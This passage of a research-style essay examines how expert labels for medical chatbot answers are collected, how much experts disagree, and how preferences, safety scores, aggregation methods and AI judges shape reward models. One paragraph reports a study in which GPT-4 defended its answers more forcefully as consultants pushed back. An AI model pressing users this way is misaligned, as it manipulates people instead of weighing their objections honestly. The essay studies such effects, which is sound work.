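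Differences in strictness show up more on a five-point scale than in yes-or-no judgements, because two physicians who would score an answer 3 and 5 might both say that it meets a criterion. But this effect is too small to explain the contrast. If each yes or no comes from applying a cut-off to a normally distributed underlying judgement, then at a pass rate of 77% the yes-or-no format roughly halves the share of variation due to strictness. On a finer scale, HealthBench's 2.4% might have been about 5%.

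The number of raters matters more, because three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists differ in general. If strictness follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for its variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. Jafari and colleagues also picked the three for their variety of specialties, theoretical approaches and patients, which probably widened the gaps between them. Even at the bottom of that interval, strictness would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in the marks for boundaries, about ten times the figure for HealthBench.

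The type of question probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. The same three psychiatrists, using the same scale, differed more about what a chatbot should be like than about whether it had answered the question. The gap between their highest and lowest averages was 1.69 points for boundaries and 1.24 for empathy, compared with 0.41 to 0.73 for the other six factors.

HealthBench shows a milder version of the same pattern. A physician who is strict about one criterion and lenient about another looks average overall, so the 2.4% doesn't include this kind of difference. In an additional check, Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for it, and that term accounted for about half of the 15.8% they had originally attributed to the criterion. Combined with the kappa, this result gives a rough breakdown of all the variation in HealthBench's marks.

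| Source of variation | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Differences that both physicians saw | 37% |
| A physician's general strictness | 2% |
| A physician's strictness about one criterion | 8% |
| A physician's reaction to one answer, or a passing lapse or change of mind | 53% |

Stable standards therefore exist in both studies, but in HealthBench they are a small part of the disagreement. The last row combines two things that cannot be separated, because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that passing inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of their residual, based on how often pathologists change their minds about atypia. That is a guess from a different task. Asking some physicians to mark the same answers again a month later would measure the inconsistency directly.

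Differences in strictness also matter less in RLHF than in testing. If raters compare two answers instead of scoring them, one who is a point stricter on everything still picks the same winner. But a rater who gives nearly every answer the same score would usually find the two tied. C gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, so about 85% of C's comparisons on that factor would have been ties.

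### What more raters would change

Averaging several raters' marks makes the result more repeatable. If one rater has a reliability of r, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three raters and the psychiatrists' overall ICC of 0.269, the formula gives 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525, the figure that Jafari and colleagues report. The table uses the formula to show how many raters each study would need to reach 0.75, the threshold for excellent reliability.

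| Judgement | Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient has PTSD | 0.67 | 2 |
| Whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion | About 0.37 | 5 or 6 |
| Whether a patient has major depression | 0.28 | 8 |
| Psychiatrists' scores across all eight factors | 0.269 | 9 |
| Which of two reasonable treatments to choose | 0.244 | 10 |
| How well a chatbot states its limits | 0.087 | 32 |

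What the average mark means depends on why the raters disagree. If a physician's marks vary from day to day, averaging reduces the variation, and a second mark from the same physician would also help. If physicians react differently to particular answers, averaging out their reactions requires marks from different physicians. Paying for more raters would make sense in either case, and these two causes probably account for most of the disagreement in HealthBench.

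If raters hold different standards, as A and C did, a panel of 32 would produce a steady average that depends on who was hired. Replacing half of the panel with psychiatrists who share C's view of disclaimers would lower the marks for boundaries, even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average may match no clinician's approach to care. A reward model trained on it could, for example, reward a half-hearted disclaimer that satisfies neither A nor C. Whoever sets the panel's rules has to choose the standard, because hiring more people doesn't show which one is right.

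When experts disagree because a question leaves out information, clarifying the question helps more than adding raters. If a user asks about a painkiller without naming it, twenty physicians could show precisely how many of them would ask which one, but the user could settle the matter by naming the drug.

### When experts agree and are wrong

Experts can agree closely and still be wrong. Regier and colleagues point out that two doctors can agree perfectly that a patient has a fever, but a diagnosis based on fever alone would group together people with very different diseases.

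The reference diagnoses in the breast biopsy study have a similar weakness. On 17 of the 240 slides, the specialists disagreed at first, then agreed on a different diagnosis from the one most pathologists chose. The study counts those pathologists as wrong, but Elmore and colleagues state that there is no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better. An AI system trained on the specialists' diagnoses would learn to agree with them, whether or not that helped identify the women who would later develop cancer.

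Efforts to increase agreement can make shared mistakes harder to see. Jafari and colleagues kept their practice session short partly because longer discussion might have led the psychiatrists to adopt one another's views. That would have raised their agreement score (ICC) even if the view they settled on was mistaken.

Experts who work separately at first are less likely to make the same mistake, but shared training can still lead them all to it. For breast biopsies, researchers could follow the patients for years and check each diagnosis against whether the patient developed cancer, but nobody collects that kind of evidence for most chatbot answers.

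## Do experts prefer the safest answer?

Experts can agree on which answer is better but disagree about what is wrong with the other one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), three evaluators with different levels of experience compared doctors' advice about medicines with a chatbot's in 70 cases. They preferred the doctors' advice almost every time and agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.943). They agreed much less on whether the advice contained a factual error (alpha = 0.486). All three found more errors in the chatbot's advice, so their preferences favoured accuracy here.

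A preference label records which answer an expert chose, but not why. If experts nearly always choose the safer answer, a reward model trained on their preferences will learn about safety. If presentation sways them, as it sways lay readers, a developer has to collect safety judgements separately. To find out which is true, researchers need experts to choose between answers and also score them for safety.

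### What the MOOVE study measured

In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed data from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform on which clinicians judge AI answers to medical questions. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from 13 language models. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (being factually correct and following current guidelines). A score of −1 or −2 counts as a clinically meaningful failure.

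Elhassan and colleagues could check each vote against the same clinician's scores for both answers in 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total. The table is calculated from their results.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Both scored the same | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
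| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues add the last two columns and conclude that 39% to 46% of votes carry no positive safety signal, depending on the criterion. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any criterion.

Leaving out ties, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. If their votes had nothing to do with harmlessness, they would have chosen the less harmful answer only about half the time. These figures are mostly evidence against the paper's subtitle, which calls preference "a poor proxy for clinical safety".

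Ties in safety scores are weak evidence against using expert preferences. If two answers both score +1 for harmlessness, a clinician has no safety reason to prefer one over the other and can sensibly choose the clearer one. Ties are more worrying when both answers are dangerous, because one of them is still preferred, much as a driving path with a perfect score could still add a threat.

The 93% figure may also be too high, because the same clinicians voted on the answers and scored them. Someone who likes an answer may score it generously on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. A stricter test would have other clinicians score the answers for harm without knowing which had won the vote.

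### Do clarity and completeness outweigh safety?

Elhassan and colleagues also predicted the votes from different sets of features. They measured each prediction with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than tossing a coin and 1 for a perfect one. Scores for accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the paper calls surface features, gave 0.588. All the features together gave 0.731.

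Converted to probabilities, these numbers mean that the model using safety scores gave the clinician's actual choice an average probability of 73% (a geometric mean), compared with 75% for the model using surface features and 83% for the full model. The surface features predicted the votes only slightly better than the safety scores, and both did very well. Daniel McFadden, the economist who devised the original measure, regarded values of 0.2 to 0.4 as an excellent fit.

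The two sets of features also overlap heavily. If they had been unrelated, combining them should have improved the prediction far more than it did. Completeness was counted as a surface feature, but an answer that leaves out a drug interaction is both incomplete and unsafe. Clarity also affects safety, since a patient can misread a confusingly written dose. Of the three surface features, only length is plainly superficial, and the published figures do not show how well length alone would have predicted the votes.

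Refusing to answer and recommending urgent care explained almost nothing (0.0002). Such replies were rare, so the result does not show how clinicians feel about cautious answers.

### Are the most popular models less safe?

The paper also argues from a comparison of whole models. It reports a correlation of −0.61, and a rank correlation of −0.64, between how strongly clinicians preferred a model and how often its answers failed on harmlessness. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that clinicians preferred the safer models, which is the opposite of the paper's message. The sign would reverse if Elhassan and colleagues had used rank numbers for preference, with 1 for the favourite.

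Neither reading matches the paper's table. Both correlations come to about −0.06 when recalculated from the 12 models listed there. The study included a 13th model, but its absence from the table cannot explain the mismatch, since even the most extreme results for it would bring the rank correlation only to −0.26. With 12 models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, so these data cannot show whether popular models are safer or more dangerous.

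The models also answered different questions. Clinicians judged that 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) failed on accuracy or harmlessness, but only 0.5% of answers about endocrinology did. A model that received many electrocardiogram questions could therefore win most of its comparisons and still have a high failure rate. Elhassan and colleagues warn about this, yet their conclusion contrasts the favourite model's 18.0% failure rate on harmlessness with 7.2% for "a more conservative model". That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the clinicians' second favourite, and the confidence intervals for the two models' preference scores overlap.

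MOOVE therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper makes, which is that clinicians nearly always choose the safer of two answers when they see a difference in safety. Their votes don't show how dangerous the chosen answer is, and in about one vote in five, they chose for some reason other than a visible safety advantage.

### Length and formatting

Length is hard to interpret because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Winning answers in MOOVE were longer than losing ones. Elhassan and colleagues also report that 49.7% of long answers failed on harmlessness, against 22.6% of short ones. However, both rates are higher than the overall failure rate for any model in their main table, so the figures cannot describe the same ratings. Harder questions may also have drawn longer answers.

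*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who put their own questions to pairs of models. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. Length no longer had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for formatting and which model wrote each answer. Bold text still made an answer more likely to be preferred, while lists made it less likely. Adjusting for style barely changed the models' ranking. Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of these mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy.

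Asking experts to score accuracy separately doesn't necessarily remove the effect of length. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers within their own specialties and judged five qualities separately. Of the five qualities, judgements of accuracy and completeness depended on length the most, and judgements of source quality the least. Each of the four AI systems won more often than it lost on both accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer one.

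Two smaller medical studies from 2026 had different results on whether experts rate longer answers higher. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, which covered hip replacement, doubling an answer's word count multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 16. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, length was unrelated to experts' ratings of accuracy or safety, and longer answers scored slightly worse for quality.

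Answer length may explain the difference. GPT-4 and GPT-4o averaged 62 and 78 words in the hip study, while the three chatbots in the spinal study averaged 294 to 462. A 70-word answer can easily omit something an expert wants to see, while the extra words in a 450-word answer may be padding.

### Citations, layout and confidence

Some of the best evidence on how presentation affects experts comes from studies in which physicians use AI advice rather than label it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions on their own, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

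The AI raised physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and sources may seem to support a wrong answer more often on confusing questions. Still, committing to the right answer beforehand did not reliably protect physicians from the AI's mistakes, so a rater who sees only the AI's answer could easily approve a mistake with a plausible citation.

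The format of AI advice can matter as much as its sources. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of AI advice. When the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed the top one 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% for those who saw a short answer.

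The lists and the step-by-step reasoning were about equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. In each format the AI was wrong on at most seven of the 20 cases, and not always the same ones, so the true effect could be much smaller. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also made the most accurate diagnoses overall. A developer could therefore show raters a model's reasoning to help them find errors, although this experiment did not test labelling.

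A model can also start to sound more confident during a conversation. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at BCG, a management consulting firm, challenged GPT-4's answers. The harder they pushed back, the more forcefully the model defended them. This is evidence about an old model's behaviour, not about anyone's labels. It may still be relevant to labelling, because about 20% of conversations in *MedArena* ran to several turns before the clinician voted.

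### When a fluent answer leaves out a warning

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin is newly prescribed the antibiotic co-trimoxazole and asks a chatbot how to take it. The combination can cause serious bleeding. A fluent answer explains when to take the tablets, what side effects to expect and why she should finish the course. Everything in it is true, but it does not mention warfarin. A plainer answer is a dense paragraph with fewer practical details, but tells her to call her doctor or warfarin clinic before the first dose.

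Suppose 100 doctors compare the two answers and 70 choose the fluent one. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The Bradley-Terry model then gives the fluent answer a reward that is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the plain answer's, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like the fluent one.

Elhassan and colleagues suggest letting safety scores override such votes. If a clinician prefers one answer but scores the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reverse that vote before fitting the model. They used this method to rank chatbots, but a developer could also apply it to training labels. If 50 of the 70 doctors scored the plain answer as less harmful, it would win by 80 votes to 20, and the reward gap would become ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If only 15 of the 70 scored it that way, the fluent answer would still win by 55 to 45.

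The override therefore helps only when doctors notice a danger and vote for the dangerous answer anyway. That is rare in MOOVE, where the override would reverse at most about 6% of the votes that Elhassan and colleagues checked. It also applies however small the difference in harmlessness is, so it would reverse a vote for a far more accurate answer that scored one point lower for harmlessness.

A developer can instead keep safety separate until the final reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a formula that OpenAI used in training GPT-5:

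reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. OpenAI's safety score measures compliance with the company's content policies on subjects such as crime and privacy, but the same formula could use a doctor's judgement of medical safety. Suppose the fluent answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and the plain answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. The last column shows the fluent answer with the missing warning added, which raises its safety score to 1.0.

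| How the reward is calculated | Fluent answer | Plain answer | Fluent answer with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 80% helpfulness, 20% safety | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness × safety | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Collecting a safety score does little if the score has little weight in the reward. With a weighted average, the fluent answer still scores higher than the plain one. Multiplying the scores reverses the order, and adding one sentence about warfarin to the fluent answer then makes its reward five times as large. Multiplying also discourages safe but unhelpful answers, because they get almost no reward.

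Multiplying by the safety score fully vetoes an answer only when that score is zero. If the raters treated the omission as a minor lapse and gave the fluent answer a safety score of 0.7, it would score 0.63 overall and win again. A fixed penalty like *ProMedical*'s would avoid this, but only if someone had classified the omission as a violation.

Raters who look only for harmful statements would give the fluent answer full marks for safety. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on cases that doctors had referred to specialists, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) found the same pattern using an AI judge. All six models averaged higher scores for harm by omission (0.79 to 2.28) than for harm by commission (0.61 at most). Safety scoring instructions should therefore list the warnings that an answer must contain, such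 as the one about warfarin.

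## How can labels from experts who disagree be collected and combined?

Even with a list of required warnings, experts have to decide whether an answer's wording is clear enough, and they will sometimes disagree. Careful preparation prevents some disagreements. When experts still disagree, the developer has to turn their conflicting judgments into labels that a reward model can learn from.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, set out a procedure for collecting expert labels. Their report describes a language model for legal, tax and news work that Thomson Reuters built from an open Qwen model. They wrote the procedure for labels used to check AI judges, but the same steps suit training labels. There is little evidence that the procedure works. Chen and colleagues say they found it effective in practice, but they don't give agreement figures from before and after or report what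 happened when a team skipped a step.

### Collecting the labels

The first step is to match experts to questions. Chen and colleagues warn that an experienced cardiologist may not be competent to judge a question about cancer, and that a tax specialist may not be competent to judge one about securities. A clinical pharmacist would be a better judge of an answer about warfarin and co-trimoxazole than a surgeon would. Narrow specialists are scarce, so a developer should find them before deciding how many answers to label. Recruiting from several institutions also helps, since specialists who trained together may share habits.

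The experts need the same facts, or each may imagine a different patient, as a psychiatrist interviewed by Jafari and colleagues pointed out. A developer can add the missing facts to the question, such as the patient's age and other medicines, or the jurisdiction in a legal case. The developer must also give these facts to the chatbot, or raters will mark it down for leaving out information it didn't have.

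Next, the developer checks the instructions and rubric. Chen and colleagues cite a review of rating instructions from major language-processing conferences, which found that 77% had at least one of eight common faults, including ambiguous definitions, unclear scales and missing rules for unusual cases. They recommend drafting the instructions with a language model, revising them by hand, and then having a language model check them for the eight faults. Fixing an unclear definition at this stage costs much less than fixing it after experts have labelled hundreds of answers.

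Next, in a pilot, the experts label a small batch alone, compare their labels and help to revise the instructions. The batch should contain varied and awkward cases, because experts may agree on easy ones even if the instructions are poor. A pilot can also show which questions are redundant. In the psychiatrists' scores, severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so asking about both added little information. The pilot should include answers from every model in the project, because the amount of disagreement can vary by model. When scoring boundaries, the psychiatrists typically differed from their average by 0.92 points for GPT-5's answers and 0.76 points for Grok 4's.

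In the main round, experts label independently before they discuss anything. Otherwise, the most confident person could sway the others, and three matching labels would amount to little more than one opinion. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and asked medical experts to adjudicate passages that might contain errors. Some experts saw no error at first but reported one after reading comments from earlier raters and GPT-5. Comments can point out real mistakes, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive wrong comment can also mislead.

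After the main round, the experts discuss only the disputed cases, which saves time. But agreement does not prove that an answer is sound. Cecil and Freedman's first-round raters were medical professionals, students training for medical careers, and AI researchers. They agreed on 77% of 1,741 passages, but they all reported an error in only six of those. GPT-5 flagged another 389 passages that the raters had passed. Judged against the adjudicated labels, a typical first-round rater caught only about 20% of the errors, and the rate was low in all three groups.

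The true rate could be even lower, because adjudicators saw only 35 of the passages that both the raters and GPT-5 had passed. It could also be higher, if GPT-5's comments led adjudicators to report errors that were not there. Either way, a developer should ask experts to re-examine a sample of the answers that everyone passed. Marking each passage separately also helps, because most of the longer answers rated perfect for accuracy overall contained at least one passage with an error.

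If two experts still disagree after discussion, a neutral adjudicator decides. Chen and colleagues advise choosing this person in advance, so that the label does not depend on who argues longest. But adjudicators also disagree. In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of medical experts adjudicated the same 114 passages and agreed on 81% of them. They reported errors in nearly all passages, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to store the original labels alongside the adjudicator's decision.

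Finally, the developer reports how much the experts agreed before any discussion, because reconciled labels agree by design. Reporting agreement for each question is more useful than reporting one overall figure. Questions with low agreement may need clearer instructions, or the experts may disagree because their values differ, which instructions cannot fix.

### Averages and majority votes

Averaging works well for numerical scores if experts share a standard and their errors are random. If one doctor is always a point stricter than the others, the developer can correct for this by subtracting each doctor's average from that doctor's scores, provided they all scored a similar mix of answers.

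Averaging experts' scores can hide a danger that only one of them noticed. Suppose three doctors score an answer's safety from 1 to 5. Two give it a 5, but the third notices a drug interaction and gives it a 1. The average is 3.7, the same as for an answer that scored 4, 4 and 3.

A majority vote needs at least three raters to settle every yes-or-no question. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), which combined labels from two annotators, tested a version of majority voting that marks ties as "uncertain". A more serious problem is that majority voting gives equal weight to a missed danger and a false alarm.

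### When one warning is enough

Suppose three experts independently check the same 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. Each expert catches 80% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

The chance that exactly two experts flag a dangerous answer is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so about 19 of the 50 dangerous answers get two flags. For a safe answer, the chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, so about 26 of the 950 safe answers do. An answer with two flags therefore has a 43% chance of being dangerous.

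| Flags | Dangerous answers | Safe answers | Chance that the answer is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 692.6 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 230.9 | 2.04% |
| 2 | 19.2 | 25.7 | 43% |
| 3 | 25.6 | 1.0 | 96% |

Now suppose that passing a dangerous answer costs 50 times as much as rejecting a safe one. If p is the chance that an answer is dangerous, rejecting it is worthwhile when:

50 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/51 = 1.96%

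If one expert flags the answer, the chance is 2.04%, which is high enough to reject the answer at these costs. Majority voting would accept it because the other two experts approve.

The margin is narrow, however. The next table gives the total cost per 1,000 answers, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Cost of missing a danger | Reject if two or more experts flag it | Reject if any expert flags it |
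|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 | 261 |
| 50 | 287 | 277 |
| 1,000 | 5,227 | 657 |

If an injury costs 50 times as much as an inconvenience, rejecting answers on one flag saves only about 3% compared with majority voting. Below a ratio of about 48, majority voting costs less. At a ratio of 1,000, as in the earlier example with a $20,000 injury and a $20 inconvenience, majority voting costs eight times as much as rejecting on one flag. A developer could also send answers with one flag to an adjudicator, which would avoid rejecting about 231 safe answers to catch five dangerous ones.

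These results depend on the experts making independent mistakes. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would miss 10 of the 50 dangerous answers instead of fewer than one, and an answer flagged by all three would have a 30% chance of being dangerous instead of 96%.

The experts also have to be good at spotting dangerous answers. Cecil and Freedman's first-round raters caught only about 20% of factual errors. If each expert caught only 20% of dangerous answers, an answer with no flags would still have a 3.6% chance of being dangerous, which is above the threshold. The developer could not safely pass any answer and would need better raters or instructions.

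### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Experts differ in accuracy, and the developer rarely knows their error rates in advance. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating these rates from the labels alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it as a loop of two steps. The loop can start from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. The first step uses the current guess to estimate how often each rater flags dangerous answers and how often they flag safe ones. The second uses those rates to recalculate the chance that each answer is dangerous. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

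Each label then changes the odds of danger according to who gave it:

a flag multiplies the odds by (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

a pass multiplies the odds by (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

In the example above, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a pass multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. If two such experts pass an answer and a third expert flags it, how much the flag changes the odds depends heavily on the third expert.

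| Expert who raised the only flag | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that the answer is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 95% | 2% | 11% |
| Same as the other two | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Nervous | 90% | 60% | 0.4% |

In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage grew to about nine to eleven points when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, as Cecil and Freedman's raters did. But the raters were simulated, and the task was classifying shop products, so the gain may differ with doctors.

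In the same experiments, a simpler weighting scheme raised a rater's weight whenever the rater agreed with the consensus. With three raters, even deliberately wrong ones ended up near the maximum weight, probably because each rater's own vote made up a third of the consensus.

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites studies in which majority voting beat more complex methods when there were 10 to 20 fairly accurate raters. Expert panels are usually smaller, and can be too small for a method that estimates each rater's error rates. Two raters giving yes-or-no labels can produce four combinations of labels, which gives three independent proportions. The method has to estimate five numbers from them, the share of dangerous answers and two error rates for each rater. With three raters there are seven proportions and seven unknowns, which leaves no data to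 test whether the raters' mistakes are independent.

The estimates are less certain when dangerous answers are rare. An expert who labels 200 answers will see only about ten dangerous ones. Even if the developer knew which ten they were, an estimated catch rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining AI judges, adds that the method fits poorly when quality varies continuously instead of falling into distinct classes.

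Adding cases with known answers, such as well-documented drug interactions, would improve the estimates. It would also help with mistakes that most of the panel shares, which the method would otherwise treat as correct.

### Keeping different views separate

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every answer has one true label, so it treats a different philosophy of care as an error. Psychiatrist C's scores for boundaries hardly varied, so the method would give them almost no weight, even if C's strict standard were right. An average would give C's view more weight, but it might not match any psychiatrist's standard.

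Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and storing that approach with each score. The developer would then average scores only on questions where agreement is adequate.

A single reward model loses the differences between experts even when it is fitted to every vote. If two of three experts prefer answer A, the model scores A higher than the alternative by ln(2) ≈ 0.69. The gap is the same whether all three found the choice close or two groups strongly disagreed. To keep the views apart, the developer needs a separate reward for each group's approach.

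Training still needs a rule for using those rewards. A cautious developer might use the lower reward. For a tool with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose approach suits it. They admit this is much harder for a general chatbot, whose next user may or may not be in crisis. They also suggest treating strong disagreement among experts as a sign that the chatbot should be more cautious on that subject or refer the conversation to a person.

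However, keeping every view preserves mistakes, such as a doctor overlooking a warfarin interaction, along with real differences in judgment. A small panel also gives only a rough idea of how common each view is in the profession.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can resolve these disputes, because it assumes that discussion will reveal a correct answer. Their objection is convincing for disputes about values but not for disputes about facts, since an adjudicator can look up whether two drugs interact. If the experts disagree about whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI, the adjudicator can only add another opinion, so the developer should disclose whose view the labels follow.

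### Who does the labelling, and for how much?

Many developers find experts through companies that recruit professionals and sell their work. These include Mercor, Surge and Outlier, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Their workers include laid-off professionals, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a republished New York Times article. That averages about $133 each per day, which suggests that many work only an hour or two a day or earn much less than the top rates.

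Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour. At that rate, paying three lawyers to spend half an hour each on an answer would cost $600. A Mercor listing offered financial advisers and accountants $90 to $150 an hour, according to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026).

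In early December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compared platforms' median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance. For roles open to US residents, the medians ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine three professions and cover advertised pay, not earnings.

There is little public evidence about how recruiters check credentials. Applicants for Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* job submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. The job does not require a professional licence, so the listing does not show how Mercor checks doctors or lawyers. Cecil and Freedman relied on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to certify their adjudicators' medical expertise. A developer can also check a licence in a public register,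 but test cases with known answers give better evidence that someone can label well.

Working conditions may affect the labels too. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature about people who train AI, follows a writer who uses the name Katya. Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her first project stopped after two days and was soon cancelled. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training session 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid of losing work again, so she rated conversations until she had to sleep. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, citing Bloomberg, also reports complaints about intrusive surveillance.

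None of these reports measured the quality of the labels, but some of the incentives are clearly bad. Insecure work encourages people to keep working when they are too tired to concentrate. Paying per label rewards speed. At *ProMedical*'s rate of $4 per comparison, a physician who spent ten minutes on each instead of thirty would earn $24 an hour instead of $8. Hourly pay removes that incentive but can reward slow work. Chen and colleagues worked closely with a stable core team of experts, who pointed out flaws in plans for collecting data and helped write two published datasets.

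Judging experts by how often they agree with their colleagues would create another bad incentive. In the three-expert example, a lone flag is a false alarm 98% of the time, so experts would learn not to raise one. Yet nearly a tenth of the dangerous answers are flagged by only one expert. Scoring experts on test cases with known answers is fairer, because an expert who is right gets credit even when everyone else disagrees.

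## Can AI judges take the place of experts?

An AI judge can mark an answer in seconds, for a tiny fraction of what a panel of lawyers or doctors would charge. Developers already use such judges, as in *ProMedical* and *Rubrics as Rewards*. How far they can trust the marks depends on whether the judge applies criteria written by experts or generates its own.

### Applying criteria that experts wrote

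AI judges have the strongest case when experts have already written the criteria. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three AI judges mark the same answers to 101 legal and financial tasks. The table includes macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria.

| Marker | Kappa with an expert | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
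| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two best judges score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, so the result is best read as a tie. Akyürek and colleagues used o4-mini for the rest of their work because it was cheaper.

It may seem odd that a machine can agree with experts more than they agree with each other, but this happens whenever the machine makes fewer random mistakes. Suppose half of the criteria are truly met, each expert marks a share a of them correctly, the judge marks a share b correctly, and everyone's mistakes are independent. Then:

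kappa between two experts = (2a − 1)²

kappa between the judge and an expert = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

PRBench's kappa of 0.589 implies that each expert is right about 88% of the time, and GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.605 implies that it is right about 89% of the time. Even a perfect judge would reach a kappa of only 0.77, because it would disagree with the experts whenever they were wrong. These estimates would be wrong if the judge and the experts misread the same phrases, since shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy.

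Medical results are similar. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' marks. Borgohain and Mariathas note that its agreement with physicians and physicians' agreement with one another both fell between 55% and 75%. They also cite a study in which a panel of AI judges reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 82,500 marks for answers to Chinese medical questions. The model's macro F1 was 0.782 against a group of physicians made up mostly of resident doctors and 0.771 against a more senior group.

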